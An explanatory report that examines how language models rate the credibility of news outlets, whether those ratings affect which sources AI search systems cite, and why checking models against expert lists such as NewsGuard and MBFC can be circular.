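The effect of an outlet's name is also easy to reduce. Changing Qwen's internal activity along the low-credibility direction cut the gap between reputable and disreputable outlets by 41%. Telling Qwen to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet cut it by 89%. Khan and colleagues had much less success with a similar instruction, but their models were choosing between articles. Anyone who wants a model to assess a page can at least compare its ratings with and without such an instruction.

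All seven models are small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the detailed internal analysis covers mainly one of them. The study didn't include regional papers or new sites. The same internal change had about 61% as much effect on seven other outlets, including NPR and Infowars, as on the original eight.

The experiments also can't show whether Qwen learned the reputations from MBFC's ratings, other people's comments about the outlets, or the outlets' own articles. If it learned them from the articles, a rating based on the name alone could still reflect the quality of the journalism.

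## Do models act on the ratings they give?

Some models act on their ratings, but others largely ignore them. Models vary widely in how well their rankings of outlets predict which outlet's article they will choose. AI search systems mostly cite news outlets that experts rate highly, but this may be because of the search engines they use rather than the models' ratings.

### Why ratings and choices can differ

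An AI search system typically queries a search engine and writes an answer that cites some of the pages it finds. An outlet's reliability is only one reason to use a page. Suppose someone asks about a fire this morning in a small town. A model might rate Reuters 1.0 and give the town's newspaper no rating, but if only the newspaper has covered the fire, the model should cite the newspaper.

Khan and colleagues found that a source's relevance to the topic can reverse a model's choice. They attached journal names to research papers and asked models to pick papers for a university seminar. Models picked papers labeled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. The effect was weaker for news outlets, perhaps because most cover many subjects.

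The search engine's ranking may also affect which sites AI systems cite. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared the sites AI systems cited with Google and Bing results for the same queries. Sites that appeared in both were ranked first by the search engine more often than in any other position (23% of cases for Bing and 15% for Google). The AI systems could be following the ranking, or the AI systems and search engines could both be finding the page that best answers the question.

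A model that cites an outlet it rates lower is therefore not necessarily making a mistake. But a model whose ratings correlate highly with an expert list may still use poor sources.

### Ranking outlets and choosing articles

Khan and colleagues compared twelve models' statements about outlets with their choices. One of their sets contained 60 news outlets, 20 each from the left, centre and right. They gave a model the names of two outlets, told it it was an experienced journalist, and asked it to rank the two by journalistic standards. They did this for every pair and scored each outlet by the percentage of comparisons it won.

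They then generated pairs of short news articles with the same content in different words. They put an outlet's name on each article and asked the model, now acting as a news editor, which one it would publish based on journalistic standards. They varied the names and controlled for the order of the articles, so they could attribute a consistent preference for an outlet to its name.

Khan and colleagues compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of outlet pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Agreement varied widely between models and between sets of sources. They conclude that predicting a model's choices requires testing it in conditions close to real use.

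Scores were also usually closer together when the models chose articles. The table gives the standard deviation of the 60 outlets' scores, in percentage points, for six of the models.

| Model | Ranking outlets | Choosing articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 29.2 | 21.0 |
| Phi-4 | 29.2 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 28.8 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 21.3 | 4.1 |
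| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.7 | 10.7 |

If a model had a strict order for all 60 outlets and always picked the higher one, the outlets' win rates would run evenly from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. Four of the twelve models came very close to that spread when they ranked outlets. When Mistral Nemo compared outlets, one that was a standard deviation above average won 79% of the time, but its articles would have won only about 60% of the time. All the models except the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, had a smaller spread when choosing articles.

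A direct ranking may make outlets look further apart than they are in practice. When a model has only two names to go on, even a very slight preference can decide every comparison, but differences in wording can outweigh that preference once there are articles to read. Khan and colleagues instead interpret the wider spread as a sign of stronger preferences.

Some preferences reversed between tasks. GPT-4.1 Mini tended to favour sources with fewer followers on X when asked to rank them, but gave more weight to high follower counts when choosing articles. Preferences also depended on how the outlet was identified. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons that used its name, but in only 53% of those that used its X handle, @apfactcheck. A model's rating of an outlet may therefore not apply when a link identifies the outlet differently.

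Even the article test is closer to a rating than to everyday use, because its prompt asks about journalistic standards. People who ask a chatbot for the news usually don't mention standards, so a model's ratings could affect its choices less in practice.

### Knowing which source is better without using it

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, made a similar comparison with invented sources, so that the reputations of real outlets couldn't affect the results. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's nationality. Each table came from a different source, for example a government agency and a social media user. They measured how much the sources' names changed each model's answer, and separately asked the model which source was more credible.

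The study tested the 13 models on 15 kinds of source comparison, giving 195 cases. In 139 of them, the model's stated preference went in the same direction as its behaviour but was significantly stronger. In 38, the stated preference and the behaviour were both significant but went in opposite directions. The models also agreed with each other more in their stated preferences than in their behaviour. The close agreement that Yang and Menczer found between models' ratings may therefore overstate how similarly the models would choose sources.

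Repetition could outweigh credibility. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over a government agency's table. Naming two users above a single table had much less effect, so the repeated text seems to matter more than the number of sources. Schuster and colleagues told the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition, which helped but usually didn't fully restore the preferences they showed without repetition. If search results contain several copies of a false story, a model might therefore accept it even if it would rate every site that published it low.

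The most recent evidence comes from Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, who tested 13 models, including some released this year. In each case, two invented observers disagreed about a fact, and one had a better record of accurate reports. The researchers asked the model which observer had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which account it supported. They then swapped the two records and left everything else the same. The effect of the swap is

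effect = share choosing B's account when B has the better record − share choosing it when A does

An effect of 100 points means the model always sided with the observer who had the better record, and 0 means the records made no overall difference. The last column gives the results of a separate test of how much the timing of events affected the answer.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records (points) | Effect of event timing (points) |
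|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 87.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 44.2 |

All six models almost always identified the more reliable observer, but only GPT-6 Sol always acted on that judgment. Swapping the observers' records had no overall effect on Qwen3.8-27B's answers. GPT-5.4 responded much more to timing than to past accuracy, which suggests that recency could override reliability in a news search. But timing and accuracy were tested separately, so the results don't show what a model would do if a newer report came from a less reliable source.

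These differences can change. In two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, adding an explicit principle for weighing evidence raised the effect of past reliability by 39 and 47 points, compared with only listing the evidence in a structured form. A developer could make some models rely more on information about sources. The test used invented observers with stated records, so the effect might differ for real outlets, whose reputations a model has to recall from training.

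Models can also fail to use their ability to judge evidence. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models business and health estimates backed by impossible statistics. One estimate, from a sample of 2,400, had a confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide, more than 50 times too narrow. Claude Opus 4.5 identified that flaw every time it reviewed the claim alone.

When Opus combined estimates from four sources, one of which gave impossible statistics, its answer was 67% of the way from the other three sources' average to that source's estimate. When that source's statistics were valid, the figure was 68%. These averages cover three examples, including one whose flaw Opus usually missed even in isolation. Telling the models to check the statistics made some of them rely less on the impossible figures, but those models also relied less on valid ones.

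### How good are the news sources that AI search systems cite?

Three audits from 2025 compared the sources AI search systems cite against expert ratings. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed real conversations from March to May 2025. Zhang, Ye and colleagues ran 55,936 queries, many based on trending topics from that summer. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) asked models to check about 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already examined.

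| Audit | Systems | Expert list | Cited sites without a rating | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | 12 search models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity | Aggregate list | 28.5% of news outlets | 90–96% of rated news citations went to outlets scoring at least 0.5 |
| Zhang, Ye and colleagues | ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Google AI Mode and Copilot | MBFC | 71–84% of sites of all kinds | No better overall than Google and Bing |
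| DeVerna and colleagues | GPT-4o Search and GPT-4o mini Search | NewsGuard | Not reported | Mostly high scores |

In Yang's audit, the share of higher-rated outlets was 96.2% for OpenAI's models, 92.2% for Google's and 89.7% for Perplexity's. These figures appear to leave out citations of unrated outlets, which made up 19.2% of all news citations. If all the unrated outlets were poor, the overall share would fall from about 92% to about 74%. That is unlikely, since they include outlets such as the Spanish sports newspaper *AS*, but the audit doesn't measure their quality. Only 9% of all citations were to news outlets.

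The results from Zhang, Ye and colleagues are less informative about news. Most of the cited sites had no MBFC rating, largely because MBFC concentrates on news and media. Wikipedia scored near the middle of the researchers' scale and made up about a third of the scored citations. Its share was 41% for Gemini, which had the lowest average score. Bing had the highest average, but 28% of its scored results were pages on bing.com. The averages therefore depend heavily on a few sites that aren't news outlets.

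DeVerna and colleagues tested models on claims that PolitiFact had already checked, which made good sources unusually easy to find. Without extra material from the researchers, GPT-4o Search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini Search did so in 44%. When the researchers excluded PolitiFact, the other cited sources still had mostly high NewsGuard scores. But searches for such claims will often find other fact-checking sites too, so the result may not apply to breaking news.

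### Is it the model or the search engine?

None of these audits can show that the models chose good sources because they judged them to be reliable. The audits recorded which pages the systems cited, but not all the pages they had to choose from. If 92% of the news pages a search engine returns come from higher-rated outlets, a model that picks pages at random will also cite those outlets about 92% of the time. If the search engine's share is 97%, a model that cites them 92% of the time is doing worse than chance. Yang acknowledges that his data can't separate the model's contribution from the search engine's.

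Some evidence suggests that a model's citations depend heavily on the search engine or database that supplies its articles. Yang reviews earlier audits of ordinary search engines, which also found few low-credibility sources in the results. He also describes a study by Jaidka and Furniturewala in which GPT-4o, connected to a news database, returned more low-quality sources than Google News did. In Yang's own audit, OpenAI's search models, which were versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, rarely cited low-rated outlets. The studies used different questions and measures, which limits the comparison.

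Differences between companies also suggest that models' ratings do not largely decide which outlets they cite. When Yang and Menczer asked models from different companies to rate outlets, the ratings were quite similar, but news citations differ considerably between companies. Yang measured how similar two models' news citations were on a scale from 0 (no outlets in common) to 1 (the same outlets in the same proportions). Pairs of models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and pairs from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58. For example, Reuters and the Associated Press together received 35% of the OpenAI models' news citations. The Associated Press received only 2% of the Google models' news citations, and Reuters was not among the 20 outlets they cited most.

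The model's judgement of outlets could still affect which pages it cites. Khan and colleagues' experiments show that an outlet's name can change which article a model chooses from the same set. To measure the size of this effect in a real search system, an audit would have to compare the pages the model cited with those it retrieved but did not cite. Zhang, Ye and colleagues note that some systems, including Grok, have begun to disclose their search steps, which could make this comparison possible.

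## Can agreement with an expert list show that a model is right?

Agreement with an expert list shows that a model is right about an outlet only if the list is right about it. It shows that the model can judge outlets only if the model didn't simply learn the list's ratings in training. Both conditions are hard to check, and most published comparisons assume that the list is right.

### How the comparison can become circular

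The problem arises in four steps:

1. Researchers treat the expert list as the truth, because they have no separate record of how accurate each outlet is.
2. The list's verdicts, or articles that repeat them, may be in the text that developers used to train the model. This is called contamination.
3. When researchers ask for a rating, the model repeats what it learned.
4. The researchers count the match as evidence that the model can judge outlets.

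A model that copies an expert list will agree with it even where the list is wrong. Suppose a list labels 100 outlets reliable or unreliable and gets 90 of them right. A model that copies the list agrees with it on all 100 outlets and is right about 90. A second model judges for itself and is right 95% of the time, whether or not the list is. It agrees with the list on only about 86 outlets, mostly because it contradicts the list's mistakes, so it scores about 14 points lower than the first model despite being more accurate.

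A model that copies its ratings from an expert list does little harm when someone asks about an outlet on the list, since they could have looked up the rating anyway. But people would mainly want a model's help with outlets that no expert has reviewed. A model that had only memorised a list would have no basis for rating those outlets, however high it scored in the tests.

### Signs that models have seen the ratings

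Wenzel Neves and colleagues searched the models' explanations for the names of the organisations whose ratings the study used. Each model had answered 7,520 prompts. MBFC appeared 88 times and AllSides 45 times in GPT-OSS 120B's explanations, or in about 1.8% of them. The names appeared in 0.04% of Llama 3.3 70B's explanations, not counting six mentions of NewsGuard, and in none of Mixtral 8x7B's.

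The researchers conclude that two of the three models were trained on data that included the expert ratings. That is plausible, but a model can learn that MBFC exists without retaining its rating of a particular outlet. Some of the prompts also used MBFC's own labels, such as "Mostly Factual", which may have led the models to refer to it. A stronger test would check whether the ratings that GPT-OSS attributed to MBFC matched MBFC's actual ratings.

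A model can also repeat a rating without naming its source, so Mixtral could have repeated MBFC's ratings even though it never mentioned MBFC. Its ratings had the highest correlation with MBFC's on the American outlets.

On longer lists, the models hadn't memorised most of the ratings. When Mujahid and colleagues asked for MBFC's factual-reporting level, the best model gave the right one for only 56.5% of outlets. The training data for the ChatGPT model that Yang and Menczer tested in 2023 mostly ended in September 2021, about a year before Lin and colleagues collected the ratings for their aggregate list. The model can't have copied that list, though its training data may have included older MBFC reviews. Its ratings still had a correlation of 0.54 with the list, slightly above the average for the nine later models.

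Contamination is a bigger worry for the few dozen famous outlets on which models came closest to the experts, because other websites are more likely to quote MBFC's rating of Fox News than its rating of a small local paper. But those websites also publish plenty of other commentary about Fox News, so a model could come close to MBFC's rating without having seen it.

The risk of contamination also differs between lists, because anyone can read MBFC's reviews online, while NewsGuard sells access to most of its ratings. If contamination raised agreement, we would expect models to agree more with MBFC. ChatGPT did in 2023 (0.60, compared with 0.51 for NewsGuard), but this is weak evidence because the two lists cover different outlets.

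### Have AI companies trained models on NewsGuard's ratings?

NewsGuard has offered its ratings to AI companies for years, but that doesn't show that anyone trained a model on them. NewsGuard (2023) announced NewsGuard for AI in February of that year and suggested using the ratings in supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. It also suggested showing the ratings next to the sources a chatbot cites, which wouldn't affect what the model had learned.

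According to NewsGuard's *Voluntary Safety Commitments by AI Models Today Only a First Step* (2023), Microsoft had access to NewsGuard's data for its Bing Chat chatbot, whose answers "often include fine tuning" from the ratings. In December 2023, McCoole wrote on NewsGuard's website that Microsoft was the first to get access (*How AI Companies Can Use NewsGuard Trust Data*). Fine-tuning normally means further training that changes the model. But Bing Chat answered questions using search results, so Microsoft could have supplied the ratings with those results, without changing the model.

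More recent statements suggest that AI companies may not train their models on NewsGuard's ratings of domestic news sites. *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026), an article in the Free Beacon, a conservative news site, reports that Anthropic and Microsoft said they don't use NewsGuard's data to train their models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't respond. NewsGuard's chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, said that AI companies "do not license our data about domestic news sites" and that the industry had used NewsGuard's data only through a product about Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources.

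This is hard to reconcile with what NewsGuard wrote about Microsoft in 2023. NewsGuard may have used "fine tuning" loosely, or Skibinski may have left out an earlier arrangement. NewsGuard markets ratings of 35,000 sources to AI companies in *Detox Your AI* and says on its website that "top AI companies" use its data, but neither page shows that a developer trained a model on the ratings.

The test results also make such training unlikely for at least two models. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick rejected about a third of the outlets that NewsGuard rates reliable, which would be surprising if they had learned NewsGuard's scores.

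NewsGuard (2026) launched its own chatbot in June, which answers only from 12,000 publishers the company has vetted. The chatbot's sources agree with NewsGuard's list by design, so checking them against the list would show only that the filter works, not how well the model itself judges outlets.

### Could the models be right and the experts wrong?

Yang and Menczer found an average correlation of 0.79 between two models' ratings and 0.50 between a model's ratings and the experts'. If two models shared only what each has in common with the expert list, their ratings would correlate at about 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. The models must therefore share a good deal that isn't in the list.

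What they share could be knowledge that the experts lack, or it could be error. Both of these made-up cases fit the published figures:

| | Models nearly right | Experts nearly right |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's correlation with the truth | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Expert list's correlation with the truth | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Errors that the models share | None | Large |
| Correlation between two models | 0.79 | 0.79 |
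| Correlation between a model and the list | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the first case, two models agree only because both track the truth. The correlation between them, 0.79, is then the square of each model's correlation with the truth, which must be √0.79, or 0.89. Dividing the models' correlation with the expert list, 0.50, by 0.89 gives 0.56 as the list's correlation with the truth.

In the second case, we assume that the list correlates with the truth at 0.90, so each model's correlation with the truth is 0.50 / 0.90, or 0.56. The models' accuracy then accounts for only 0.31 of the 0.79 correlation between two models, and the other 0.48 must come from shared errors.

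The second case seems more likely, because the models learned from much of the same text and the experts actually examined the outlets. This argument rests on how the ratings were produced, since the correlations fit both cases equally well.

Agreement among expert lists doesn't by itself show that they are accurate, because experts who shared errors would also agree closely. Lin and colleagues found correlations between lists ranging from 0.32 to 0.90. If the lists made independent errors, two that each correlated with the truth at only 0.56 would correlate with each other at about 0.32, the bottom of that range.

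### Are the expert lists independent?

Some of the six sources in the aggregate list aren't independent. The table shows where each one gets its judgments and how it depends on others.

| Source | Where its judgments come from | Dependence on others |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Its own analysts | None known |
| Ad Fontes Media | Its own panels of analysts | None known |
| MBFC | Its own reviewers | Counts failed fact checks by other organisations |
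| Iffy index | MBFC's low-credibility ratings | Depends entirely on MBFC |
| Lasser's compilation | Lists by several media and fact-checking organisations | Depends on those lists |
| Eight fact-checkers | Their own trust in each site | Researchers chose the sites partly from existing lists |

MBFC is one of six sources in the aggregate list but has a disproportionate influence on it. It supplies four of the 16 columns that Lin and colleagues combined (accuracy, lack of bias, and the average and minimum of the two), and a fifth comes from the Iffy index, which repeats MBFC's judgments.

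Lasser's compilation draws on lists such as Fake News Watch, one from the *Columbia Journalism Review* and the French list Décodex, so its agreement with any of them is partly a result of how it was made. The project's public documentation names its sources, so anyone who wants to use the compilation to support another list can first check whether it draws on that list.

The eight fact-checkers made their own judgments, but the 60 sites they rated came partly from lists by BuzzFeed News and PolitiFact. Eighteen of the sites publish fake news, and almost any competent raters would agree about those, which raises the correlation with other lists. The fact-checkers came from the International Fact-Checking Network, and Lin and colleagues describe MBFC's reviewers as affiliated with the same network. People who share training and standards may make the same mistakes.

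Two raters using the same evidence is less of a problem than one copying the other's verdict. If both mark down an outlet because it published the same false story, each has a valid reason for its rating, whereas a copied rating adds no evidence about the outlet.

A formula shows how much shared errors matter. If the errors of k equally good lists all correlate with each other at c, averaging the lists is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

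k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

If the errors in six expert lists correlate at 0.2, the lists together provide as much evidence as three lists with unrelated errors. If the errors correlate at 0.5, they provide as much as 1.7 such lists. Nobody can calculate this correlation from the lists alone, because that requires knowing where each list is wrong.

NewsGuard, MBFC and Ad Fontes Media are the best sources for testing whether experts converge, since each has its own reviewers and methods. NewsGuard let Lin and colleagues publish only five of its scores as examples. This is how they compare, with all ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

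| Outlet | NewsGuard | MBFC | Ad Fontes Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Before It's News | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

The three raters agree closely on most of these five outlets, including those in the middle. The examples are hand-picked and too few to prove much, but this kind of agreement is better evidence than a match between MBFC and the Iffy index.

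The exception, Before It's News, could help test for copying. MBFC rates the site far higher than the other two do, so a model that gave it about 0.4 rather than nearly 0 would probably be following MBFC. With a few dozen outlets where the other two agree and MBFC differs, researchers could estimate how much a model relies on MBFC in particular.

### How good are the lists as a standard?

Lin and colleagues argue that experts who use different criteria still rank outlets in a similar order, so the differences they see between outlets "may be veridical", meaning real. Agreement makes it unlikely that the rankings are mostly noise or one company's arbitrary judgment, but "may" is appropriate because the experts could all be making the same mistake.

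The raters are also accountable in ways that a model isn't. A publisher with a low NewsGuard score can read the reasons and reply. If a model gives the same publisher a 0.3, the publisher has nobody to complain to, and the model's explanation may not be the real reason for the rating. Publishing the reasons makes errors easier to find, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone corrects them.

One weakness is that the criteria measure more than truth. Under NewsGuard's rules, an accurate outlet that fails the four criteria on ownership, advertising, management and authors scores 75, while one that regularly publishes false claims but passes the other eight criteria scores 78. A model that ranked the accurate outlet higher would be right about accuracy, but the comparison would count it as wrong. This is an extreme case, since an outlet that often publishes falsehoods will usually fail the criterion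 on responsible reporting too.

A single score for each outlet can also hide differences between topics. Suppose 20% of an outlet's health articles contain serious errors but only 2% of its other articles do, and one article in ten is about health. The outlet's overall error rate is 3.8%, which may earn it a good score. A model that warned a reader about the outlet's health coverage would give better advice than the list but would seem to disagree with it.

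### Charges of political bias

Conservative critics say NewsGuard favours the left. *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets* (Vazquez, 2023) cites an analysis in which liberal outlets scored 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. The article appeared on NewsBusters, a site run by the conservative Media Research Center. A gap in averages can't show bias by itself, because the right-leaning outlets in the sample may be less accurate.

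Sibarium objects that NewsGuard scores China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, more than twice as high as Newsmax, a conservative American outlet. This is a fair challenge to a scale that is supposed to measure reliability, but an outlet with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as reliable. For example, outlets scoring 40 and 20 would both be in NewsGuard's unreliable group.

NewsGuard replies in its *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026) that many left-leaning outlets score lower than comparable right-leaning ones. It gives three examples: Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, the Washington Examiner higher than the Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller higher than Daily Kos. These pairs show that NewsGuard doesn't always favour the left, but the company chose them itself, and three pairs can't rule out that it favours the left on average.

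Other experts don't all agree with the order in these examples. On the public aggregate list, which leaves out NewsGuard's ratings, the Daily Caller (0.47) also scores higher than Daily Kos (0.41), but MSNBC (0.59) scores higher than Fox News (0.53). The ratings are from different years, so some outlets may have changed. Still, a model that rated MSNBC above Fox News would be right by the aggregate list's standard but wrong by NewsGuard's.

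NewsGuard also points out that Consortium News, a left-wing site, sued it for defamation and lost. Complaints from both sides don't prove that a rater is neutral, since it could treat one side much worse than the other and still draw complaints from both.

The dispute has become a legal one. Andrew Ferguson, now chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused NewsGuard in late 2024 of organising advertising boycotts to censor conservative media. In May 2025 the FTC demanded a large set of records from the company, including all documents about its ratings. NewsGuard called the demand unconstitutional retaliation for its journalism, and the FTC rejected that argument.

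According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, NewsGuard sued in February 2026 and the FTC withdrew its demand on April 16. The FTC said it no longer needed the records after a settlement with three advertising groups. The settlement bars those groups from steering advertisers' money based on journalistic standards unless the advertisers explicitly ask. A judge denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction, and the company appealed.

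The appeals court heard arguments on October 6. NewsGuard's lawyer told the judges that the First Amendment restrains the government and protects private parties, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses To Block FTC Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). The judges asked what harm the FTC's actions had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

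A ruling is unlikely to show whether NewsGuard's ratings are accurate. The case is about what the government may do to a company that publishes ratings, and NewsGuard argues that the First Amendment would protect its ratings even if they were biased.

### Tests that avoid the circle

A test can avoid circularity by using ratings the model can't have seen, or a standard other than an expert list. The main options differ in how fully they avoid it.

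| Test | Could the model have learned the answers? | Does it treat an expert list as the truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Outlets launched after training | No | Yes |
| Outlets re-rated after training | Only the old ratings | Yes |
| Swapped or invented names | No | No, but it doesn't measure accuracy about real outlets |
| Politically balanced public panels | Possibly | No, it uses public opinion |
| Error counts from a new sample of articles | No | No |

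Eldifrawi and colleagues tested a system on 60 outlets, half of them too new for Llama 3.3 to have memorised MBFC's verdicts on them. But the system was both trained on MBFC's labels and scored against them. The 92% agreement therefore shows that the system can apply MBFC's approach to new sites, which is useful if MBFC's approach is sound.

Outlets that MBFC has re-rated could show more directly whether models copy its labels. MBFC changed its scoring rules in January 2025, so some outlets may have new labels even though their journalism hasn't changed. Researchers could ask models trained before and after the change to rate those outlets. If the newer models' ratings shifted in the same direction as the labels, and their ratings of other outlets didn't, the models would probably be copying MBFC. The test would have to wait until the new labels had reached the training data.

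Khan and colleagues and *Brand-as-Memory* both swapped names, which measures how much a name influences a model but not whether that influence is justified. Researchers can test this with invented sources, because they decide which sources are reliable. Zhang, Jiang and Lu gave models two observers with known records, so they could tell which one a model should prefer without consulting an expert.

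Panels of ordinary people can help test whether experts' politics determine their ratings. A panel is balanced if each party's average counts equally. If Democrats give an outlet 0.8 and Republicans give it 0.3, its score is 0.55, even if the sample contains far more Democrats. The combined ratings in Pennycook and Rand's study agreed well with the experts', so the experts' ranking doesn't seem to be merely the view of one party. However, ordinary people can't rate obscure outlets well, and they may have picked up the same reputations as the models.

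Wenzel Neves and colleagues provide the nearest thing to a test of models against the public, although their surveys didn't weight political groups equally. These are the correlations with the average public rating:

| Rater | 27 American outlets | 20 German outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| MBFC | 0.70 | 0.77 |

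In the United States, MBFC's ratings agreed with the public far better than the models' did. The comparison with party groups showed the same mismatch, because the models ranked outlets differently when using the survey's scale than when using MBFC's labels. MBFC's labels may have helped the models recall MBFC's ratings, or the models' trustworthiness ratings may have measured something other than accuracy. Comparing those trustworthiness ratings with MBFC's labels would help show which is more likely. If recall is the explanation, that agreement should be much lower.

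Counting errors in articles would be the most direct test of a model's ratings. Researchers would draw a random sample of recent articles from each outlet, hide the outlet's name and have people check the factual claims against documents and other primary evidence. They could then compare the error rates with both the models' ratings and the experts'. The test would work even if a model had copied an expert list, because the copy would be only as accurate as the list.

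Checking enough articles would be difficult. To distinguish an outlet with errors in 2% of its articles from one with errors in 20%, researchers would need to check about 45 articles from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To distinguish 5% from 10%, they would need about 430 from each. The test would therefore be practical for hoax sites but take much more work for ordinary newspapers, where models and experts disagree most.

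Existing fact checks can't replace a random sample, because fact-checkers choose claims that look doubtful or that many people have seen. A well-known outlet can therefore collect more failed checks than a little-known one that makes more mistakes. Failed fact checks also make up 40% of MBFC's factual-reporting score, so using them as the standard would favour MBFC and any model that had learned its ratings.
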